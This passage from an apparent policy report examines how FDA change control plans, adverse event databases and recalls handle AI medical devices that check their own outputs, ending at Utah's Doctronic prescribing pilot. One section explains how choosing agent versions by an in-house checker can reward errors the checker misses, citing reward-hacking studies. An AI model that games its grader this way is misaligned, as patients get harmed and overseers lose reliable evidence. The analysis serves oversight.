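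An outside laboratory could test the conversation without putting patients at risk. It could record people with diabetes reading out glucose values in different accents, over background noise and with corrections such as "one forty, no, one fourteen", then compare what they said with what the app recorded. If the app made no errors in 1,000 independent readings, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 0.3%, or roughly one wrong reading a year for a patient who reports daily.

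The laboratory could next run the true and recorded values through the same treatment plans and count how many doses rose or fell. Symptoms would need a separate test, in which patients describe them in their own words and clinicians decide which descriptions should have locked the app.

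## Predetermined change control plans and updates tested by the manufacturer

An outside test of UpDoc would apply only to the version the laboratory tested. When the FDA cleared the app, it also authorized a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets the company make listed changes without a new application. The company tests those changes itself. Because a plan can cover changes to a self-check, the self-check in use may differ from the one the FDA reviewed.

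### What the law allows

Congress added section 515C to the device statute in December 2022. Under this section, a manufacturer doesn't need a new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with its authorized change control plan. A similar rule covers devices with premarket approval.

The FDA can authorize a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes, so a company can't get a weak checker cleared by promising to improve it later. For a 510(k) device, the changed version must also remain substantially equivalent to the predicate.

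The FDA may require a plan to include performance requirements, labeling for the changed device, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended. The agency could therefore set a minimum catch rate after every update, but the statute doesn't require it to.

Competitors have to compare their products with the version that the FDA originally cleared and can't use a version changed under a plan as their predicate. A checker that becomes more lenient under a plan therefore does not automatically set the standard for similar products.

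### What a plan contains

The FDA explains what it expects in nonbinding guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA's August 2025 reissue keeps the same three parts:

- a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and states whether people or software will implement it, how often, and whether every customer will get the same version;
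- a modification protocol, which explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update; and
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The protocol has to set the acceptance criteria in advance. If a change fails them, the company should record the failure and not release the change. The company may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Repeating the test makes sense if a server crashed, but the company itself decides what caused the failure.

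The FDA reviews the plan before authorization but doesn't approve the results of each update. The company produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it in its own files. If the company later applies for a new authorization, it should summarize the changes it made, but the FDA does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate.

FDA recommends keeping test data separate from training data and generally collecting the two at different sites. It doesn't ask for an outside body to choose or hold the test cases, so testing under a plan can fall well short of external validation.

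### When a new application is still needed

A predetermined change control plan covers changes that would otherwise need a new application. The changes should be specific, testable, and intended to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA gives three examples: retraining to improve measured performance, accepting new inputs such as images from another brand of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients the device already covers. The device must keep its intended use.

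A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A change listed in the plan usually needs one if the company departs from the agreed method. In one FDA example, a company with a skin lesion tool for primary care providers wants to release a version for patients. The company needs a new application because the plan did not address the risks of patients using the tool on their own. By the same reasoning, the company behind Ruth's renewal app would probably need one before removing the pharmacist who handles uncertain cases.

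Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new application. If a company doesn't follow its plan, its device may count as "adulterated and misbranded", which would make it illegal to sell and allow the FDA to seek a seizure or an injunction.

The guidance also covers software that updates itself. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates case by case, and suggests that companies limit what an update can change and discuss the plans with the agency before applying. It also asks whether a company could return devices to an earlier version. The guidance does not rule out automatic updates for any kind of device, or for checkers. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes that in Europe, the AI Act sets the rules for systems that keep learning.

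### UpDoc's plan

FDA's decision summary for UpDoc refers to six categories of change but lists only five. The table gives examples from each of those five, with a hypothetical error that the company's software tests could miss.

| Category | Examples of planned changes | An error the tests could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Default values and definitions | Glucose target, number of readings in an average, maximum dose, definitions of symptoms | A new definition of low blood sugar symptoms leaves out a word that patients use |
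| Insulin products | New insulins, updated dosing ranges | A range is right for most patients but too high for those with kidney disease |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, sliding scales | The app records 50 grams of carbohydrate instead of 15 |
| Interface | Spanish and Mandarin versions, new layouts | The app confuses *sesenta* (60) with *setenta* (70) |
| Data input | Apple HealthKit, new glucose monitors, voice commands | The app treats a reading taken after breakfast as a fasting one |

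The company must run three kinds of automated test on every change, and all must pass. Unit tests check one small piece of software at a time. For example, engineers might enter Marcus's true readings of 138, 142 and 140 and confirm that the software raises his dose from 30 to 33 units. Integration tests check that the parts work together, for example that a reading of 140 in the conversation reaches the dosing software as 140. Regression tests repeat earlier tests to see whether the change has broken something that used to work.

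A 100% pass rate suits the dosing rules, because each calculation has one right answer, but it is less informative about speech. If the app misheard 1% of spoken readings, it would still pass a test of 50 readings without a mistake about 60% of the time. Ruling out an error rate above 1% would take about 300 readings without a mistake. The summary doesn't give the number of tests or mention recorded speech.

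The plan also requires imported data to match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors. This should catch an app that reads 7.8 mmol/L (the unit used in many countries) as 7.8 mg/dL instead of 140 mg/dL. However, a reading can match exactly and still come from the wrong time of day.

Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the company cannot use the plan to let a language model choose doses. But deterministic rules can still become less safe. The plan allows the company to change how many readings go into an average, and a wrong reading has more effect when the average includes fewer readings. When the app records Marcus's 140 as 104, a three-reading average is 12 too low, but a two-reading average is 18 too low. Every unit test would still pass because the calculations would be correct.

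New dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting, may carry more risk. If a plan gives one unit of mealtime insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, recording 50 grams instead of 15 raises the dose from 1.5 units to 5. The summary says changes must not alter "core clinical decision-making", and it's hard to see how adding carbohydrate counting fits that condition. UpDoc could reply that the clinician would still set the formula.

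Redefining symptoms directly changes a self-check, because reported symptoms can lock the app. Automated tests can confirm that the software follows the new definition, but not that the definition is right. The plan relies on clinical review by subject matter experts for that, and the summary doesn't specify whether they are independent of the company. Depending on the risk, the company must also run human factors evaluations, which could reveal whether Spanish speakers have trouble with the new version.

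Some other plans require evidence of diagnostic accuracy. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, using test patients whose data was not used in training. The company also had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients. A similar requirement for UpDoc might limit the share of spoken readings that the app records incorrectly.

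### Lowering the checker's threshold

Suppose Ruth's app renews prescriptions when its confidence is at least 0.95. The pharmacist has too many referrals, so the company lowers the threshold to 0.90.

In the earlier example of 10,000 drafts, 200 of them wrong, the checker stopped 180 wrong drafts and 490 correct ones. At the new threshold, it stops 174 wrong drafts and 196 correct ones. The pharmacist gets 300 fewer referrals, and false passes rise from 20 to 26. The error rate among all released renewals rises only from 0.21% to 0.27%, but as with ChestLink, the rate is higher among the newly released cases, where 6 of the 300 (2%) are wrong.

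A plan can probably cover this change. In an FDA example, a company retrains a hospital monitor to give fewer false alarms. The new version needs no new application if its false alarm rate falls significantly and its sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the original's. The FDA also asks companies how they will prevent an improvement on one measure from causing an unacceptable decline on another.

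The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the one just before it. The comparison with the original prevents a gradual decline. If a company compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a loss of two percentage points each time, five updates could lower a catch rate from 90% to 80%.

The guidance leaves the size of the margin to each plan. It also doesn't require a separate error rate for the newly released cases, or more weight for errors that could cause serious harm. Even with these requirements, a small test could not establish whether an update stayed within the margin. In the example, the checker misses 26 of the 200 errors instead of 20, so its catch rate falls by three percentage points, but the true loss could be from about 1 to 6 points. To show with 95% confidence that the loss was below five points, the company might need a test with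 1,000 errors, or 50,000 ordinary drafts.

### Retraining the checker on the agent's own outputs

A company with thousands of past renewals may want to use them to retrain its checker. In the same example at the old threshold, the pharmacist reviewed the 670 drafts the checker stopped, so the company knows which of those were wrong. Nobody reviewed the 9,330 it released. If the company labels all the released drafts as correct, only 20 of its 10,000 labels will be wrong.

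The 20 wrong labels belong to exactly the cases the checker wrongly passed, so retraining on them would teach it that renewals like Ruth's are safe. If the company used the same labels for testing, a better checker that stopped Ruth's renewal would be marked as raising a false alarm.

Separating training data from test data would not fix this, because both sets would contain the same kind of mistake. The labels have to come from a better source. FDA asks companies to justify how they determine the correct answer and to state whether any part of that process is automated. It also asks whether errors in the labels are independent of the device's errors or tend to occur in the same cases.

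In the guidance's example of software that recommends ventilator settings, a company that has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol needs a new application. Likewise, if the plan for Ruth's app promised labels from pharmacists, the company couldn't replace them with the agent's outputs without going back to the FDA.

A company could instead propose in its original plan to use labels from the agent. The FDA would probably question this closely, but the guidance doesn't forbid it or specify how many labels must come from clinicians.

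A pharmacist could review a random sample of released renewals, but a sample of 1,000 would contain only about two false passes. The company would find more by looking for patients who later had a dangerous potassium result or whose records later showed a drug that the agent had missed.

### Using the checker to approve a new version of the agent

The device's own checker is a convenient acceptance test. The company can run a new agent on 10,000 past cases overnight and count how many drafts the checker stops.

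Suppose the old agent got 200 drafts wrong and the checker stopped 180 of them. The new agent gets 150 wrong, but the checker stops only 100 of them. If the checker stops 490 correct drafts in both cases, the total number of stopped drafts falls from 670 to 590. The new agent looks better because it makes fewer errors and has fewer drafts stopped, but false passes, the wrong drafts that the checker lets through, rise from 20 to 50.

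This could happen by chance, but repeated updates make it more likely. If the company keeps whichever versions pass the checker most often, it may select for errors the checker can't detect. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites studies that measured a similar effect, called reward hacking, in models trained on medical scoring guides. It cautions that this evidence comes mainly from preprints.

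The guidance defines the reference standard as the "most suitable standard" for establishing each patient's true condition. A company would struggle to show that its own checker meets this definition, since the checker is part of the device under test and already misses some of the agent's errors. FDA's question about correlated errors also applies. However, the guidance does not prohibit using the checker as the reference standard, and *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* notes that the guidance sets no validation thresholds for AI graders.

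The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper goes a little further. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA wants the experts who grade a device's outputs to be independent of the company and the model's developer, and says this would "still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". A checker that the company built would not meet that condition. But the discussion paper is not guidance, and it doesn't specify what evidence a company needs for an update that an AI grader has selected.

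*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that a company document an independent clinical evaluation of any such update under the plan's modification protocol. The company could still use its checker to discard poor versions early, then have clinicians grade the best one. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether its proposals are feasible or beneficial.

### Updates by the supplier of the foundation model

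A predetermined change control plan assumes that the manufacturer decides when its device changes. If the device runs on another company's foundation model, that company may decide instead.

Suppose the model behind Ruth's app changes overnight, and its confidence scores rise by 0.03 on the same drafts. Renewals that would have scored 0.93 now score 0.96, above the app's unchanged threshold of 0.95, and go straight to the pharmacy. The effect is the same as lowering the threshold. If the agent and the checker both use this model, the update may change the errors of both at once.

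The manufacturer's existing duties are the same no matter who made the change. It must evaluate how a modification affects its device and file a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. To do this, it has to know about the update, preferably before patients are exposed to it.

A plan could cover a move to a newer model, but the FDA wants planned changes to be specific, and a company can't describe in detail a model that its supplier hasn't built yet. The guidance allows plans to include updated operating systems and cloud infrastructure. Treating a new foundation model as a cloud update would be hard to justify, because the model can change what the device tells patients and what its checker stops.

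In the discussion paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate these changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options for changes in general range from a note in the company's quality records to FDA authorization before release, and include a PCCP. The agency has not chosen among them. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026.

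The FDA also raised the idea of a voluntary, confidential file in which suppliers could describe their models. Innolitics notes that the file could include commitments to announce updates. It would help reviewers, but as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains, it would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device manufacturer would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

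Manufacturers can already take some precautions. Innolitics, which sells them consulting services, recommends contracts with model suppliers that fix the model version and require notice of changes. This gives the manufacturer time to test a new version, though it will still have to switch if the supplier retires the old one. In 2024, the firm asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test nightly would be enough to detect an unannounced change.

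A nightly test would detect large changes but could miss small ones. If UpDoc normally misrecorded 1% of readings, a test with 500 recorded readings would find about five errors a night. A jump to 15 would be obvious, but a rise from five to seven would look like ordinary variation. The test would also have to cover the checker separately, by including wrong drafts and counting how many the checker stopped.

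### How many devices have plans, and what the public can see

Few companies use these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who did the research, call this a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices and conclude that unidentified barriers must be discouraging companies.

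Manufacturers also rarely updated their models before plans became available. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) identified only six FDA-authorized devices whose makers had retrained the model. It points out that leaving a model unchanged can endanger patients too. If a checker misses a newly discovered kind of error, a plan may let the company fix the checker sooner. Regulators therefore have good reason to want more plans, provided their tests can detect when a checker has become worse.

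Dabek and colleagues also found that the available information included a list of changes for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a procedure for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. About 31 of the 43 plans had all four. These figures show how often each part was reported, but not how demanding the tests were.

FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates, though companies may leave out trade secrets. After an update, the labeling should describe the change and the device's current performance. Of the plans with a notification procedure, 70% relied on changes to the labeling or instructions, and 30% included direct messages to users.

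UpDoc's summary is fairly detailed by these standards. It lists the changes and the types of test, and says that patients and clinicians will receive change summaries in the app and the web portal. A hospital could use those notices to decide when to repeat its own tests, but it would not know how many cases the company tested, or how often the app recorded a spoken reading incorrectly before and after the update.

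## Adverse event databases and the errors a self-check misses

After a device goes on sale, the FDA learns about many of its problems from reports by manufacturers, hospitals and patients. These reports helped reveal failures in automated external defibrillators (AEDs), which also check themselves. An AED analyzes the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and delivers a shock if needed. Most AEDs spend years on a wall or in a cupboard, so they regularly test themselves and signal whether they are ready for use.

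A false pass by an AI tool is much less likely to lead to a report, because the harm can look like ordinary illness.

### Defibrillators that passed their own tests

In 2007, Defibtech recalled 22,197 AEDs because a self-test could clear a low-battery warning from an earlier test. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Lifeline AEDDefibtech Sentry* (2007), the operator might then not know that the device could not deliver a shock.

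Cardiac Science recalled about 300,000 AEDs in November 2009 for a similar problem. Their green ready light could come on even when certain electronic components had failed, according to an FDA alert reproduced by TheBigRedGuide. The company told customers that the fault was very rare. It predicted one case in about 75,000 devices and knew of two cases in which an AED had been unable to deliver treatment (Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation). It released new self-test software for two models in February 2010, but the FDA found that the update detected only some of the defects (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, 2010).

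The largest case involved Philips' HeartStart AEDs, which test themselves daily, weekly and monthly and give a triple chirp if they find a serious fault. In September 2012, Philips began recalling about 700,000 of them because a resistor could fail and prevent a shock. The FDA warned owners again in December 2013, in a notice that an association of oral surgeons passed on to its members (AAOMS's *FDA issues safety communication on HeartStart automated external defibrillators from Philips Healthcare* (2013)). The FDA advised owners to keep the recalled AEDs in service until they had a replacement, because trying a faulty AED was better than not trying one.

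Philips (2013) responded that the self-test would detect a resistor failure and that the company had received no reports of patient harm. Federal lawyers later alleged that the company's fixes had not fully solved the problem and that complaints had continued. In 2017, a court barred Philips from distributing some of its defibrillators until it took corrective steps, according to the Department of Justice's *District Court Enters Permanent Injunction Against Philips North America and Two Executives*.

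Philips acknowledged in its *Medical Device Recall/Notification* (2018) that the resistor had failed during treatment in 13 cases, out of more than 45,000 uses in which an AED delivered a shock. Five of the patients died and two survived; Philips did not know what happened to the rest. These outcomes can't show whether the fault killed anyone, because two survivors out of seven is close to the 25% survival rate that Philips cites for cardiac arrests in which a bystander uses an AED.

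Philips also wrote that its self-tests catch over 99% of critical problems. A figure like this can easily be too high, because the company learns of a missed fault only if someone needs the AED and then reports the failure. Suppose 1,000 AEDs each develop a fault and the self-test detects 950 of the faults. If people report only five of the other 50, the company will calculate a catch rate of 950 out of 955, or 99.5%, when the true rate is 95%.

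A self-test also can't detect a fault that hasn't happened yet. In all 13 cases, the AED delivered at least one shock before the resistor failed, so the last self-test may have been correct at the time. Owners could also cause a false pass. Philips warned that removing and reinserting the battery of a chirping AED might reset it, so that it showed as ready when it could not deliver a shock.

### How the reports led to stricter rules

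From January 2005 to September 2014, the FDA received about 72,000 reports of automated external defibrillator (AED) failures. Manufacturers had issued 111 recalls since 2005, affecting more than 2 million devices, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2015). Many AEDs had reached the market through the 510(k) route. In early 2015, the FDA ordered manufacturers to apply for premarket approval instead, which also lets the agency examine how they make their devices.

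Some commenters on the proposal argued that the reports exaggerated the danger. According to the order in the Federal Register (2015), they said most reports came from self-tests that had found a fault before anyone needed the AED, which in their view showed that the safeguard worked.

The FDA agreed that many self-test failures don't indicate a problem with a device's overall quality. But it said some reveal serious design or manufacturing problems, and these count as adverse events if a recurrence could leave an AED unusable in an emergency. The same reasoning could apply to AI tools. If the checker in Ruth's renewal app began stopping twice as many wrong drafts, patients might be unharmed, but the agent would have become less reliable, and more errors would probably be getting past the checker.

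The FDA also acknowledged that it usually doesn't know how many devices are in distribution, so it couldn't calculate failure rates. It had used the reports to look for design and manufacturing faults. It added that the 510(k) rules had not required companies to report many of the changes that led to recalls, and that advance notice might have prevented some of those recalls. A predetermined change control plan similarly lets AI companies make changes without a new submission, although the FDA reviews the planned changes first.

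AED failures were relatively easy to notice. Owners could hear the chirps, and rescuers could tell when a device didn't deliver a shock. Engineers could then open the device and find the broken part.

### Who must report problems

A federal regulation, 21 CFR Part 803, sets out who must report problems with medical devices. It treats hospitals, nursing homes and some outpatient centers as "user facilities", but doctors' offices are exempt.

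| Who | What they must report | Deadline after learning of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, to the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days in some urgent cases |
| Importers | Deaths and serious injuries, to the FDA and the manufacturer; certain malfunctions, to the manufacturer | 30 days |
| User facilities | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
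| Individual doctors, patients and caregivers | Nothing, but they can report voluntarily | None |

A death or injury counts if the device may have caused or contributed to it, even through a user's mistake. A malfunction counts if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

These definitions suit a defibrillator better than a diagnostic program. Part 803 defines a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications, including the claims in its labeling, or to perform as intended. LumineticsCore detected 87% of patients with more than mild retinopathy in its main trial, so if it misses a patient, the manufacturer could argue that it performed as labeled. The manufacturer would still have to report the miss if it learned that the patient might have been seriously harmed as a result, but such harm could take years to emerge.

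The consultancy Hardian Health takes a stricter view in *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, arguing that a missed cancer should surely be reportable because the patient could be seriously harmed or die. A regulator could settle the question by specifying which wrong outputs from an autonomous tool count as malfunctions, even when the overall error rate is within the labeled range.

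### What a report contains

A typical MAUDE report gives the type of event, the date, who reported it and the name of the device. It may also include a model, serial or lot number, standard codes for the problem, and a written account of what happened. The manufacturer may add the results of its investigation.

The standard report form has no separate box for the software version or the checker's result. A reporter can mention both in the written account, but many won't know them. The unique device identifier, a code the FDA requires on most devices, can help because it should include the version number for downloaded software. But the reporter may leave the identifier out, and it might not change when a supplier updates the foundation model behind the product.

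Even a recorded version number can be ambiguous. The FDA's record of the Defibtech recall describes the affected software as "version 2.002 and earlier" in one place and "earlier than version 2.002" in another. An owner with version 2.002 couldn't tell from the record whether the recall applied.

In 2026, the FDA replaced its reporting databases with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). It launched AEMS in March, starting with drugs, vaccines and cosmetics, and announced that it would replace MAUDE in May. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Guide* (Chen, 2026), written by a device industry specialist, describes AEMS as the main public system for device reports as of June. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, and people can search reports on different kinds of products in one place.

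The FDA's announcement mentions no new field for software versions or self-checks. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that electronic device reports will no longer support some older event codes.

The data also have the same weaknesses as before. FDA warns that AEMS contains duplicate and incomplete reports, that nobody has verified the reports, and that a report doesn't prove a product caused the event. People also can't use the reports to estimate how often a problem occurs.

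### Why a false pass may never be reported

Suppose ten days after her renewal, Ruth feels weak and her heartbeat becomes irregular. A hospital doctor finds that her potassium is dangerously high and stops both the lisinopril and the spironolactone. The doctor recognizes this as a well-known effect of combining the two drugs, so the case seems fully explained.

The doctor may not know that an app renewed one of the prescriptions. A conscientious doctor might report a drug reaction to the FDA, but would name the drugs and not the app. The company's log shows a routine renewal that the checker approved, so the company has nothing to report unless someone connects the reaction to the renewal.

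Other false passes would be just as hard to recognize. If UpDoc recorded Marcus's glucose incorrectly and raised his insulin dose too much, he might have low blood sugar, which is common in people who take insulin. If ChestLink cleared an X-ray that showed an early tumor, a doctor might find the cancer a year later and assume it had developed after the X-ray.

The FDA might learn of only a small fraction of these errors. In the earlier example, Ruth's app made 20 false passes in 10,000 renewals, or 200 in 100,000. As a rough estimate, suppose one in ten causes serious harm, someone suspects the app in one in ten of those cases, and half of those people report it. The FDA would receive one report for every 200 false passes. If an update doubled the error rate, the FDA would receive two reports per 100,000 renewals instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

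An AED failure during a rescue is easy to notice, but a false pass is often discovered only if someone rechecks a decision that looked right.

### Reports on AI devices

Adverse event databases contain very few reports on AI devices. Hardian Health searched for reports and recalls involving stand-alone AI software, meaning software that isn't part of a physical machine. It found none for ten product categories, which cover 244 authorized devices. These categories include software that detects fractures, flags urgent scans and looks for signs of cancer.

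Autonomous eye screening had only one adverse event report, for AEYE-DS. In LumineticsCore's trial, the software missed disease in 25 of the 819 patients who received a result. At that rate, 10,000 screenings would leave about 300 patients with undetected disease. Few of them would suffer serious harm soon afterward, which may partly explain why there are so few reports. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that false passes are rare.

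Hardian Health considers three explanations: nobody uses the products, they never fail, or nobody reports their failures. It favors the third, noting that radiologists readily describe AI tools' errors but rarely seem to report them. But it gives no figures on how much hospitals use each product, so low use could still explain some of the empty categories.

Some manufacturers do look for errors and report them. Hardian Health found 137 reports on software that simulates blood flow in the heart's arteries. Many came from HeartFlow, which regularly reviews its own results and has reported possible missed disease. The maker of RayStation, a program for planning radiation therapy, reported more than 90 minor problems, none of which led to a recall. A regulator who ranked products by number of reports would therefore put careful companies' products near the bottom.

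Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) took a broader approach and included machines that contain AI. It found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of these (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest may concern hardware or users, but some may also involve an AI error that the person who filed the report didn't recognize.

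One set of reports concerned Medtronic's implanted heart monitors. The company's AI software works much like a self-check, screening the monitors' alerts to remove false ones. Medtronic says the software has greatly reduced false alerts but acknowledges that it can misclassify real abnormal rhythms. At least 16 reports claimed that the monitors had failed to recognize an abnormal rhythm or a pause in the heartbeat.

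Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 reports and found only one missed event, with no harm to any patient. It attributed some of the other reports to problems displaying data, but declined to explain fully what happened in each case. The company could investigate because it had access to the data, but readers of the public reports could not tell whether the monitor had missed a rhythm, the AI had removed a correct alert, or a screen had failed to show the data.

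The manufacturer and the reporter may also disagree about whether there is a safety problem. One report alleged that Sonio Detect, an AI program for prenatal ultrasound, mislabeled fetal structures. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue". The report didn't describe any harm. Someone would need the ultrasound images and the program's labels to settle the matter.

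The FDA may have fewer specialists to follow up on such reports. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one unit were laid off or left in early 2025. These scientists had tested AI models in different clinical situations and looked for declines in performance. A government spokesperson said the FDA was still recruiting digital health and AI experts.

### Recalls of AI devices

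Recalls are somewhat stronger evidence of a problem than individual reports, because the manufacturer has decided to correct or remove a product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared the FDA's list of 950 AI devices with the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them (6.3%). The study counted a recall separately for each device it covered, so one fault could appear several times.

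Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 recalls, more than any other cause. If any of these devices had a self-check, it evidently didn't prevent the error. But the study did not record which devices had one, or how anyone discovered the errors.

About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices. The researchers estimated that only 3.4% of AI devices had a recall in their first year. The comparison with all 510(k) devices may exaggerate the difference, because many AI devices were new when the study ended. A device on the market for ten months could only have had an early recall.

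Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for factors such as clearance year and specialty. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to release products too quickly. Large companies may also have more customers to notice faults, and the study did not adjust for the number of users.

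A later study found weaker evidence that clinical testing matters. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed 903 AI devices from authorization until a recall or the end of August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. The estimated recall rate was 39% higher for devices with no information about clinical studies than for devices with published studies. But the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high, so the data are compatible with no difference.

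Ren and colleagues also found that devices flagged in a tool that collects safety reports had about four times the recall rate of other devices, but the interval was again very wide, from 1.01 to 13.1. If the link is real, reports can help identify devices with serious faults, but they cannot show how many faults never lead to a report or a recall.

Recall studies can also miss software problems that companies fix without labeling the update a recall. Lee and colleagues note that their count excludes such updates. A company that discovers its checker has been too lenient might raise the threshold overnight, and if it treated the change as a routine improvement, the change wouldn't appear in the recall database.

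### TruDi and the question of cause

TruDi is a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system. In the roughly three years TruDi had been on the market by then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found that the agency had since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025.

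Most of the injuries allegedly happened after the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain through the nose, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One claims that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them.

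Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. The company said there was no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury.

Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but Reuters doesn't give the number of operations in each period. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would have stayed about the same. Doctors may also have become more likely to report problems, or the company may have changed other parts of the system. Sinus surgery can injure an artery even when surgeons don't use a navigation system, so even a well-documented injury doesn't show what caused it.

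Integra is therefore right that the reports can't prove its product caused the injuries, but for the same reasons they can't show that the AI is safe. To test either claim, an investigator would need the position that TruDi displayed, the instrument's true position, the software version, and the number of operations with and without the AI.

### What a report would need to reveal a false pass

A report on Ruth's renewal would need six kinds of information, shown here with invented details.

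| Information | In Ruth's case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | App 4.2, the checker's rules and threshold, and the foundation model | Shows whether the problem began with an update |
| Input | Ruth's answers, her pharmacy record and her last blood test | Shows that the spironolactone was missing |
| Checker's verdict | Approved with a score of 0.97; no rule blocked it | Shows that the checker let the error through |
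| Action | 90-day renewal of lisinopril, sent to the pharmacy | Shows what the patient actually received |
| Outcome | Dangerously high potassium ten days later; two nights in the hospital | Shows how serious the error was |
| Count of uses | 50,000 renewals with this version | Allows an estimate of how often the error happens |

Most of this information would come from the company's log, because neither Ruth nor the hospital would have it. The input contains private medical details, so the public report could include a summary and a reference number, while the company kept the full record for the FDA to inspect. The company would also have to save the log at the time of the renewal, because the checker's verdict might differ if the case were rerun later with a new foundation model.

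The company should report the number of uses separately for each version. Suppose the FDA receives six reports of serious harm from the old version of the app and six from the new one, but the company used the old version for 200,000 renewals and the new one for 50,000. The reported rate is four times as high with the new version, but without separate counts the two would look equally safe. With so few reports, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 15, but the difference would still be enough reason to investigate.

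But a better form would not help if nobody suspected the app. The company would have to look for false passes itself, for example by checking whether patients had a dangerous blood test result or a hospital stay soon after a renewal. The FDA raises such active monitoring in its 2026 discussion paper, and Utah has separate incident reporting for its AI prescribing pilots.

Companies could also report how many actions the checker stopped and how many of those were wrong. The AED reports included many faults that self-tests had caught, and the FDA used the reports to look for problems in the devices. For Ruth's app, a sudden drop in stopped drafts would be a reason to investigate whether the checker had started missing errors.

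## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Ruth's renewal app is invented, but since January 2026 people in Utah have been able to use a similar one. The company Doctronic runs it under an agreement with the state. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, and later phases loosen that review. Each phase is supposed to supply the evidence for moving to the next, so it matters how many cases the doctors review and what they can see.

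### How the state waiver works

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to authorize prescriptions. In 2024, the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily exempt a company from a state rule if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose of these exemptions is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

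The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms for Doctronic. All parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorizes a prescription renewal. It also agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals for patients they have never dealt with.

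The waiver lasts 12 months and covers about 190 drugs, including both of Ruth's. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients keep their right to sue.

Schedule B of the agreement is Doctronic's proposal. It cites as evidence a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both of Doctronic's chief executives co-wrote the study. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study is weak evidence about renewing long-term drugs.

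### What the system checks

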